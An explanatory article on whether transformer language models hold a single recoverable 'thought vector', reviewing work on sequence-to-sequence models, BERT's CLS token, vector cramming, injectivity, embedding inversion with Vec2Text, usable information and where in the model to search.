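# Whether a transformer's hidden layers contain a recoverable embedding of a whole thought, and how to look for it

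## Hidden states, sentence vectors and the idea of a thought vector

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them layer by layer. The vectors between input and output are called hidden states, or activations. The model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, but no separate one for a whole sentence.

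A model can summarise a paragraph, translate it, or answer a question about it in words the paragraph never used, so something in the network must carry the paragraph's content, though not necessarily in one place. A *thought vector* would be a single vector from which one could recover the content of a whole sentence or passage. The "thought" is what the text expresses as a unit, whatever its exact wording. For example, "The Senate rejected the bill" and "The bill failed in the Senate" express roughly the same thought in different tokens. The term is older than the transformer and came from networks that were built to have a thought vector. Transformers aren't built that way, so researchers have to look for one.

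### One sentence through a transformer

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into units, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut the sentence "Nobody told Maria the train was late." into eight tokens: the seven words and the full stop. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width, which stays the same from the first layer to the last.

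Each token position now has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer adds two things. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

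where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward network. At the start the stream holds little more than the identity of the token, as researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The layers enrich it from there.

Attention is the only step at which positions exchange anything, so any sentence-level content has to come through it. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe it in plain terms. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The network takes the scalar product of one position's query with the keys of the others, scales the matches so that they sum to 1, and uses them as weights for mixing the values:

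$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vectors. A layer computes many such mixtures in parallel, and a linear map combines them into the term $a$ above.

The condition $s \le t$ limits where the whole thought can be found. In a decoder-only transformer, the kind behind GPT and Claude, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, because the model learns by predicting each next token and the answer would otherwise be in its input. So the hidden states at "Nobody" contain nothing about Maria or the train, at any layer, and the states at "Maria" can contain at most a guess about the rest of the sentence. Only from "late" onwards can a state reflect the complete statement, and even there the sentence might have continued ("late again").

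At the last layer the model multiplies each position's vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The *logit lens* is the simple idea of doing this early, on a hidden state from the middle of the model:

$$\text{lens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_{\ell,t}))$$

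where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its own unembedding. The result is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. It assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and in early layers this fails: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the readouts there as uninterpretable. There is also a limit that better coordinates would not cure. The lens returns single tokens. It could rank "late" or "Maria" at the top, but a list of words does not specify who failed to tell whom.

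The hidden states form a grid of layers × positions × width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 that reads 20 tokens produces 32 × 20 = 640 hidden states, or 2,621,440 numbers, not counting the vectors from the lookup table. Each hidden state corresponds to one token at one layer, and none is reserved for the sentence as a whole.

One vector has enough room for a thought the length of a sentence. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 332 bits to write down, while 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each come to 65,536 bits. There is still reason to doubt that one vector holds the whole thought, because training rewards good next-token predictions, and the model can make those by going back to the separate tokens whenever it needs them.

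### Networks that had to have one

In 2014 this was different. Several groups were building translation systems out of two recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running state as they go. An encoder read the English sentence, its final state went to a decoder, and the decoder wrote French. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, wrote the probability of a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ as

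$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

The English sentence enters the right-hand side only as $v$, the encoder's final state, which consisted of 8,000 numbers in their network. The decoder could predict some of the translation from patterns in French alone, but all its information about the English sentence had to come through $v$.

After training on 12 million sentence pairs, the system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. The 34.8 came from an ensemble of five networks, which encoded each sentence as five vectors. A single network scored 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues argued that $v$ should capture meaning rather than wording, because a translation is a kind of paraphrase and training on translations should give sentences with similar meanings similar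 vectors. Their evidence was a two-dimensional plot of the states for a handful of phrases, which grouped by meaning, depended on word order and changed fairly little between active and passive. The plot is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how well the vectors capture meaning. Later researchers trained probes on sentence vectors to measure this.

The term "thought vector" appears in a review of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), where it means the encoder's final state, trained to be "a good representation of the thought expressed by the sentence". Geoffrey Hinton, who did most to popularise the term, hoped to use thought vectors for more than translation. In a 2015 talk at the Royal Society in London, he proposed turning each sentence of a document into a vector and then modelling reasoning as a sequence of such vectors. In his slides for a later talk, *Artificial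 Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he calls the thought vector a language-independent pattern of neural activity. On this view, a thought is a big activity pattern, nothing like a symbolic expression, and people refer to it by a string of words that causes it or that it causes.

The engineering claim that a network can pass a sentence through a single vector is separate from the claim about what thoughts are, which doesn't require a single vector. One can hold either without the other. The grid of 2.6 million numbers is also a big activity pattern, and nobody doubts that it carries the sentence, so if it counted as a thought vector, there would be nothing to search for. The interesting possibilities are the strict one, a single vector, and similar ones, such as a few vectors that jointly encode the content of the passage. *Sequence-level representation* is a convenient name for the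 wider class, which includes any encoding, in one vector or several, of a property or content of the whole text.

Ray Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, rejected the engineering claim from the start. He opened a 2014 workshop on semantic parsing by telling the audience that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. His web page *You can't cram the meaning of a whole* records the line with two expletives masked. It was only a slogan, but other researchers soon had quantitative results that seemed to support it.

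Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. In an early form of attention, they kept one vector per source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted sum of them, $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$, for each output word $i$. When both versions were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored 26.75 BLEU and the single-vector one 17.82, and the single-vector version's score dropped steeply as sentences grew longer. One test sentence said that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The single-vector network translated the beginning of the sentence well but ended it with *en fonction de son état de santé* ("depending on his state of health").

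This only partly vindicates Mooney. The losing network's vector had 1,000 numbers, an eighth of what Sutskever and colleagues used, and they reported no trouble with long sentences. They credited feeding in the source words in reverse order, which also raised their score from 25.9 to 30.6. Their single-vector network outscored the best attention model of Bahdanau and colleagues, which reached 28.45 on the same test set, though their network also had the larger vocabulary. The 2014 results therefore show that a small vector loses information from long sentences, but not that every vector does.

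Attention removed the need to fit a whole sentence into one vector, because the network could use a vector for every word. The transformer went further and dropped the recurrent network altogether. *Deep Learning for AI*, by the three researchers who had defined the thought vector in 2015, presents it as an advantage that attention lets networks operate on sets of vectors, where traditional networks used single vectors.

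### BERT's CLS token

BERT, an encoder-only transformer that Google researchers released in October 2018, has something like a slot for the whole text. Its attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on the entire input. BERT also puts an extra token, CLS (for "classify"), in front of every input. This token doesn't represent a word, so its vector is free to collect information about the rest of the input. That made the final CLS vector a natural candidate for a sentence embedding, a vector whose distance from other sentences' vectors reflects how similar their meanings are.

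It turned out to be a poor one. Used raw, it often did worse than an average of older word vectors, even though those give each word the same vector in every context and averaging them ignores word order.

The likely explanation is how BERT was trained. It learned from two tasks. In the first, it predicted hidden words using the vectors at those words' positions. In the second, it judged whether one stretch of text had followed another in the original document, using a linear layer applied to the CLS vector alone. The CLS vector therefore only had to support a yes-or-no answer, and a rough match of topic was often enough for that. For example, "he likes playing" may well follow "my dog is cute", and "how do magnets work" probably doesn't. The task didn't reward BERT for placing two paraphrases close together or for recording who did what to whom.

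BERT's developers recommended using the CLS vector as the input to a classifier and training the whole model further for the task, and it worked well for that. Later models became good at sentence embedding because they were trained for it. What a position in a transformer holds depends on what training rewarded, so we can't assume when searching inside one that a position holds a summary of the text just because it could.

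### Three forms of the question

Training a decoder-only model neither forces it to form a thought vector nor rules one out, so whether it has one is an empirical question. A compact summary might well help with prediction, and the model might form one for that reason. But "does the model contain the thought?" can mean three things, which are easy to confuse.

The question can be about text the model has read. For example, after the model reads "Nobody told Maria the train was late", does a hidden state carry that statement? A good test is whether someone given only the vector could tell the statement from "Maria told nobody the train was late", which has the same words but a different meaning. This form of the question is the easiest to check because the text is available for comparison.

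A thought vector can also be about text the model is about to write. Before the first word of an answer, the hidden states may already contain the gist of the whole answer, or the model may work it out token by token. One can test this by comparing what is recovered from the hidden states with the answer the model then writes. This comparison is less exact than one with text the model has already read, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same state can lead to different answers. At most, the state holds a plan or a range of possible sentences.

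The question can also be about something the model works with but never writes. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it output the count. A refined version of the logit lens, applied to the intermediate layers, produced "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. These single words are far from a whole thought, but they illustrate the kind of unwritten content this form of the question is about. This form is also the hardest to settle because there is no text to check the answer against, so the evidence has to come from changing the hidden state and observing what the model does.

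A real model may hold all three kinds of content in the same 4,096 numbers. At the full stop after "late", the residual stream might carry what the sentence said, a forecast of the next one, and other things. Anyone who extracts a plausible sentence from that vector still has to work out which kind of content it represents.

Researchers use four main tools to look for an embedding of a whole thought. Pooling combines the vectors of many token positions into one, for instance by averaging them. Probing trains a small model on frozen hidden states to predict a chosen property of the text, such as its topic. Decoding turns a hidden state into words about the past input, the coming output or the state itself. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run to see how the output changes.

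## What would count as finding one, and why stored information is not enough

Pooling, probing, decoding and patching return something for nearly any vector. One can always take an average, and a decoder that writes fluent English will do so even when its input is noise. Anyone who searches for a thought vector should therefore settle in advance what would count as finding one. Four tests seem reasonable:

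1. A reader who has the vector recovers the content better than a reader who lacks it (the recovery test).
2. The candidate is one vector, or a pool of several made by a fixed rule (the size test).
3. The vector follows what the text expresses and not how it is worded (the content test).
4. The model itself uses the vector (the use test).

A "reader" here is any person or program that takes the vector and tries to tell what the text expressed.

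The recovery test needs a comparison because language is predictable. A decoder that has already written "Nobody told Maria the train was" will often continue with "late", whatever vector it has received. The test should therefore measure how much better the decoder does with the sentence's own vector than the same decoder does with no vector or with another sentence's vector.

The size test rules out the trivial answer that the whole grid of hidden states carries the sentence. An average over all tokens is acceptable, as long as the same rule is used for every text. If the researcher picks the best position separately for each sentence, that choice supplies some of the information.

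For the content test, the embedding of "The dog bit the man" should be close to those of "The man was bitten by the dog" and the German *Der Hund biss den Mann*. It should be further from that of "The man bit the dog", although that sentence has exactly the same words.

Testing whether the model uses the vector means changing the vector and checking whether the model's output changes to match. Without this test, the vector could be a by-product that the model computes but doesn't use.

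### Who saved whom

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues ran a strict version of the content test on BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each they made a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version with the same syntax ("The author saved the lawyer"). At every layer they took each sentence's vector at the full stop, or at the CLS token in BERT, and measured the cosine similarity between each new version and the original. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

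Similarity between the vectors followed syntax and did not reflect who saved whom, whereas people's similarity ratings did. If the vectors had followed content, the passive version would have been the closer one. Averaging over all tokens did not qualitatively change the result. The researchers also found little evidence of the roles in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads did track the roles reliably, whatever the syntax, so the models had computed who saved whom, but this information had little influence on the vectors.

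All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may do better. Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure, because it sums over all the directions in the vector. A state could carry the roles in three of its 4,096 directions and still fail the test. This is a reason to let a reader choose which directions to use, but the result then depends heavily on how capable the reader is.

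### Three kinds of inaccessible

People who call a model's thoughts hidden or inaccessible can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the content is absent from the output, like the word "halfway", which a modified logit lens found while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five. "Output" should then mean the text that the model writes, because the full list of next-token probabilities contains much more information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, in exact arithmetic, two different prompts almost never lead to the same probabilities. It also cites work in which researchers trained programs that often recovered prompts from those probabilities.

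They may mean that simple tools can't read the content, as when the logit lens returns nonsense or a linear probe does no better than chance. This result depends on the tool as well as the vector, so a better tool could change it.

Or they may mean that the model can't report the content when asked. Denning and colleagues avoided asking because, to answer "What is the agent of this sentence?", a model has to understand the question and the word "agent" as well as the sentence. A model may therefore answer wrongly even though it has the roles right, or answer correctly by using a shallow heuristic.

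A thought can be inaccessible in one of these senses but not in another. "Halfway" was absent from the output, yet a fairly simple tool could read it. A model might translate "The author was saved by the lawyer" perfectly, so that its output shows who saved whom, while a linear probe on its last hidden state fails to find those roles. Anyone who claims that a thought is inaccessible should say which sense they mean, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

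### How much fits into one vector

The 65,536 bits of a vector with 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold much more than one sentence. If a vocabulary has $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, each token takes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ bits, so the number of tokens $L$ that fit into a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each is bounded by

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token takes just under 17 bits to store, and the bound comes to about 3,860 tokens. A text of 1,568 tokens, a few pages, needs at most about 26,600 bits, well under half of the capacity. In practice it needs far fewer, because real text is predictable and one only has to store what a good predictor would get wrong.

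It would not be surprising if a vector could hold several pages of text, but a language model may not be able to read them back.

### Vectors that experimenters made

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested this directly. They froze a language model and put one extra vector $m$ in front of a text $t_1, \ldots, t_N$, in the place where the vector of a first token would go. Then they adjusted $m$, and nothing else, to make the text as probable as possible:

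$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid m, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Each text gets its own vector, and optimising it took 10 to 20 minutes on a large GPU for the longest texts. The test used 50 passages from old books, and a length counted as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The longest successful length was 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B (the names end with the number of parameters).

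Llama-3.1-8B can predict many of the tokens from the preceding ones using its knowledge of English, and Kuratov and colleagues included this as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens on average and removed about 4,870 bits of uncertainty, which is 7% of its nominal capacity.

They then tried sequences of random words. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 792 tokens from one vector, and the vector supplied about 4,540 bits, close to the figures for the books and for fan fiction published after the model's release (about 4,770). The limit seems to be a fixed amount of surprise, whatever the text is about. This weakens the result as evidence of thought vectors, because a list of random words doesn't express a thought, yet the vector held about as much information for it as for a passage from a novel.

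The vectors also fail the content test, because even identical wording doesn't put two of them close together, let alone identical meaning. When the researchers started the optimisation from different random points, they got very different vectors for the same text. The cosine similarity between two of these vectors was almost never above 0.8, and the values overlapped heavily with those between vectors for different texts. Blends of two vectors for the same text also produced errors.

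Reaching the 99% threshold also doesn't show that the model can reproduce the text on its own. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, meaning the model sees the correct preceding tokens each time it predicts the next one. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model continue from its own output instead. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 0.4% because the few remaining errors were in the first two tokens, and the model generated the rest of the text from that wrong beginning. In another set, accuracy was 99.96% with teacher forcing but averaged 40% without it, with a spread so wide that the model must have reproduced most texts either almost completely or hardly at all.

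To fix this, they built the vector up token by token, adding the next token only once the model reproduced everything so far without error. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, all of them correct in free generation. The claim about capacity therefore still largely holds.

The interpretation has less support. Tarasov and colleagues put crammed vectors in front of multiple-choice questions while leaving the original text in place. Accuracy fell moderately but consistently, and performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out its answers. It recovered when they blocked attention to the vector in the early layers. They call the vector's effect "brittle steering", meaning that it pushes the model into producing one particular string. This makes the use test harder to pass than it first looks. The crammed vector changes the output, but we'd also expect the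 model to be able to do other things with a thought, such as answer a question about it, and it can't do that with the vector's content.

Two related papers describe the same kind of object. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes adding a new token to a frozen model's vocabulary for each text and overfitting the token's vector to that text. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that a frozen model can accurately produce many tokens of text in a single pass. Both papers are about what a frozen network can decode, which could be very different from what it encodes when it reads.

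An earlier experiment came somewhat closer to a space of meanings. In *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani and Suresh (2020) froze GPT-2 and trained one vector of 768 numbers, the model's width, for each sentence. They added it at every position to the token embeddings, to every layer and just before the output. From this vector, GPT-2 generated sentences of up to 100 words without teacher forcing and scored 98.4 BLEU against the originals. With a vector of 192 numbers, it scored only 35.3.

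The error was about five times as large on sequences of random tokens as on real sentences, which suggests that the vectors depend on what GPT-2 has learned about English. Subramani and Suresh also took points along the straight line from the vector for "Mine is a long and a sad tale!" to the vector for a sentence about an old civil war cemetery. From these points, GPT-2 generated "It's a long and a sad story" and then "It's a long-running civil war".

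The change from "tale" to "story" is only a hint that nearby vectors have related meanings. GPT-2 tends to write grammatical English even when perturbed, some of the other blends produced gibberish partway, and several different vectors could recover the same sentence. More importantly, GPT-2 never forms this vector when it reads the sentence. The experimenters made it, as they did the vectors in all the cramming work, so its existence isn't evidence of what a hidden state contains in ordinary use.

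### Every prompt has its own hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, deal with vectors that the model does form itself. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of a prompt $s$, in a decoder-only transformer with parameters $\theta$. Their theorem is that, with probability one,

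$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

In outline, the proof starts with the squared distance between the last hidden states of two different prompts, as a function of the model's parameters. A transformer's operations are very smooth, so this function is real-analytic, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters by hand that separate the prompts, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Parameters drawn at random therefore have probability zero of making the two states equal. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

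They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its two representations was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62.

This matters a good deal for privacy. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits hidden states handles a "functionally lossless copy" of what the user typed. The theorem matters much less for our question, because it already holds for random parameters. An untrained transformer also gives every prompt its own hidden state, so this property can't be a sign that the model has understood anything.

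Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens by running the model on them, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the observed one. It then repeats this at each following position, using the tokens already recovered. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

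However, SIPIT needs the hidden states at all positions, and it recovers only one new token from each, the token at that position. It can therefore work even if no single state holds the sentence in readable form. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the full set of GPT-2's last-layer states, one per position, and treats computing the answer as the difficult part, since injectivity already guarantees that there is only one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard and essentially counts a model as invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it.

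The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers use finite precision. By the arithmetic above, 4,096 numbers of 16 bits can take at most $2^{65,536}$ different values. At about 3,900 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit, so some of them must share a last hidden state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, and nobody is likely to run into such a pair by accident. But hidden states can become harder to tell apart well before collisions are unavoidable. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions at any layer of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models tested, even after rounding the states to 8 bits, but the separation between the hardest pairs of prompts shrank as the context grew longer and the rounding coarser.

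### Recovering a text from its embedding

The most impressive recovery of text from a single vector comes from work on text embedders, models that turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a program called Vec2Text to recover the text from its vector. One network makes a first guess. The program then embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector, and passes the difference to a second network, which revises the guess. It repeats this revision for up to 50 rounds.

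One test sentence described Nabo Gass, "a German painter and glass artist" born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but called him only an artist and said he was born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. By the fourth round, the text matched the original exactly.

With the open embedder GTR-base, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 61%, but 8% when passages averaged 81 tokens. A single guess without correction recovered between 0 and 1% in all three settings.

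This vector passes the size test, and the embedder forms it in ordinary use. But the embedder was trained to produce one vector per text, so its vector doesn't show that a model trained only to predict the next token would form one. Exact recovery of the text is also an odd thing to want from a thought vector, because a vector that encoded only content wouldn't preserve whether the text said "the Senate rejected the bill" or "the bill failed in the Senate".

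When Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the vectors, search performance fell by only 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its former value. The vector's coarse position seems to carry what the text is about, and its fine detail the wording. However, they hadn't trained Vec2Text on noisy vectors, and it might have done better if they had.

The four main results compare as follows:

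| Result | Who formed the vector | What the reader had | Content test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | The experimenters, for one text at a time | One input vector and the frozen model | Fails |
| Subramani and Suresh | The experimenters, for one sentence at a time | One vector, added at all positions and layers, and the frozen model | A few suggestive blends |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | The language model, while reading | The states at all positions of a layer, and the model | Not tried |
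| Morris and colleagues | A text embedder, trained to do so | One vector per text, and the right to query the embedder | Partly, by training |

None of these experiments altered a hidden state that a language model had formed by itself and then checked how the model's behavior changed, so they don't show whether the model uses the information stored there.

### Usable information

Most of the trouble so far comes from the ordinary notion of information, Claude Shannon's, in which a vector is informative about a thought if the two are statistically dependent, however hard it is to get from one to the other. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could break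 the code, even though they look like noise to everyone else.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers (the letter no longer stands for the vocabulary). Each reader $f$ takes a vector $x$ and returns probabilities for the content $y$. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best permitted reader, and the usable information is how far the vector reduces it:

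$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the reader gets no vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the defined quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear readers of a certain kind, the quantity equals the fraction of variance explained, up to a scaling factor.

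Suppose that half of our sentences have the lawyer saving the author and half the reverse. A reader without the vector has 1 bit of uncertainty about who saved whom. If the best linear reader always assigns 90% probability to the right answer, 0.15 bits remain, so the usable information is 0.85 bits. If it can't do better than 50%, the usable information is zero. Shannon's measure gives the full 1 bit in both cases, because the two sentences have different hidden states. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues is therefore compatible with that of Denning and colleagues, who found hardly any trace of the roles in the hidden units.

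Usable information also fits our question better because it can increase through processing, whereas Shannon information can't. Each layer of a transformer computes its states from those of the layer before, so no layer can contain more Shannon information about the thought than the original tokens do. By that measure, the best thought vector is the text itself, which is absurd as an answer. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, and we are looking for something similar in a transformer, namely a layer where content previously spread over many tokens has become easy to read from one vector.

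*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which is the information in a vector that a reader can use beyond what another variable already provides. If that variable is the recovery test's baseline, such as the preceding words or the average of the raw token embeddings, the conditional measure gives the vector's gain over the baseline.

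The price is that one has to choose the readers, and the answer depends on the choice. Vec2Text recovers 92% of the passages with correction and none with a single guess, from the very same vectors. Very powerful readers bring a problem of their own. Imagine a reader that contains a complete language model and manages to get the text out of a vector. It can then read the text, work out what it means and report the thought, even if the vector held nothing but a list of tokens. In that case the reader has done the thinking. Very weak readers err in the other direction and miss content that the model itself could use. (The controls that researchers use with probes are largely about this, and a later section covers them.)

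For the use test, the readers that matter are the model's own remaining layers. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* describes a tool that goes some way towards measuring what they pick up, the Fisher information matrix of a hidden state $h$:

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)\, \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)^\top\right]$$

Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small push to $h$ changes the next-token probabilities most. Two prompts could have states that differ only in directions where a push has almost no effect. The state would still identify the prompt, but the difference would hardly affect the next token. It might affect later tokens, since later positions can attend to this one, so a small effect on the next token doesn't prove that the model never uses the difference.

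### What a failed search shows

If a probe or decoder trained on hidden states does no better than the baseline, the failure shows that this type of probe or decoder, with this much data, couldn't use the information at this layer and position. With short prompts and good precision, Nikolaou and colleagues are right that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". The failure also has little to do with whether the model could report the content or will write it later.

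When a search fails, the method is often at fault. Nikolaou and colleagues compared SIPIT with an older gradient-based technique for discovering prompts. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts, while the older technique recovered none after an average of 6,133 seconds. In preliminary tests on GPT-2, Subramani and Suresh scored 99 BLEU when they added the vector everywhere in the model, 45 when they added it only to the embeddings, and 3 when they added it just before the output. Someone who saw only one of the two low scores could have wrongly concluded that no such vector exists.

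A search can also fail because it is in the wrong place. If Denning and colleagues had examined only the hidden units, they might have concluded that the models don't work out who saved whom, but the attention heads showed that they do. This kind of failure suggests that the content lies in how positions relate to each other, which would count against the idea that a single vector holds it.

A decoder may also fail because it had too little training data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from examples, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the permitted decoders. A large decoder's failure after training on a few hundred sentences therefore shows very little. If a linear probe fails after training on a hundred thousand, that at least shows that a linear readout of the property it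 was trained to predict is poor.

A failure to find a thought embedding is stronger evidence if the same tools have succeeded on vectors whose content is known to be readable. Text embedders are a convenient control because Vec2Text has already recovered 32-token passages from their vectors. Suppose a decoder can tell "The lawyer saved the author" from "The author saved the lawyer" using an embedder's vectors, but with the same amount of training can't do so at any layer or position of a language model. The decoder is then unlikely to be the problem. The language model may still hold the thought across many vectors, but the case that a single vector holds it would be weak.

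## Choosing the layer and the token position

Experiments suggest that the best layer and token position to search depend on the model and on the property of the text one is looking for, and that the obvious starting point, the last layer at the last token, is often not the best choice.

### Should there be a summary position?

A decoder-only transformer doesn't have to gather a sentence's meaning at one position because, unlike the recurrent translation networks of 2014, it keeps every earlier state available. Suppose the input contains "Nobody told Maria the train was late." and the next sentence begins with "She". The model can attend back to "Maria" to predict "She". If a question about the train comes three paragraphs later, it can attend back to "train" and "late".

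The model doesn't need to store a summary at one position, but doing so would save computation. Combining "nobody", "told" and "Maria" into a statement about who knew what takes several layers, and without a summary, every later position that needs the statement has to combine them again. If the full stop already holds the combination by layer 5, any later position can fetch it in layer 6 with one attention step. Training can also encourage the model to form a summary, because errors at later tokens change how the model computes the states that those tokens attend to.

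The theory of prediction gives another reason to expect one. Imagine that a process with a few hidden states produces the text, and that an observer sees only the tokens. The most the observer can know is a probability for each hidden state, called the belief state $b$. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, then Bayes' rule updates the belief after each token:

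$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Two pasts with the same $b$ have the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. The belief state is therefore a complete summary of the past for the purpose of prediction.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looks for $b$ in transformers trained on such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every position for all inputs and found a linear projection of the final residual stream in which the activations closely resembled that fractal. Learning to predict had led the network to encode, at each position, a summary relevant to the whole future.

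A belief state for English would be close to a thought vector. "The Senate rejected the bill" and "The bill failed in the Senate" make nearly the same continuations likely, so their belief states should be close together. In Mess3, every next-token prediction depends on the belief state, so the network has to compute it at each position. In English, the next word usually depends on a small part of the preceding text, and the rest can stay in the hidden states at earlier positions until a later prediction depends on it. The experiment shows that prediction can produce a readable summary at a single position, but it is much weaker evidence that a large language model forms one for every sentence.

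### Candidate positions

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the last position is a natural place for any computation that depends on all of the input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model they studied, information about a nine-token trigger phrase collected at the last position in layers 3 to 7 of 32.

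A researcher who reads the last position can still decide what the text ends with. Chat models also use control tokens, fixed markers that come after the whole message and show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

| Position | Text it can draw on | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Everything so far | Every text has one | The word differs between texts, so the vectors differ for reasons other than content |
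| Comma | Everything up to the comma | The same token in every text | The sentence is unfinished |
| Full stop | The complete sentence and what came before | The same token in every text | Some models make little use of it |
| Paragraph break | The complete paragraph and what came before | The same token, at the end of a larger unit | The state may be about the next paragraph |
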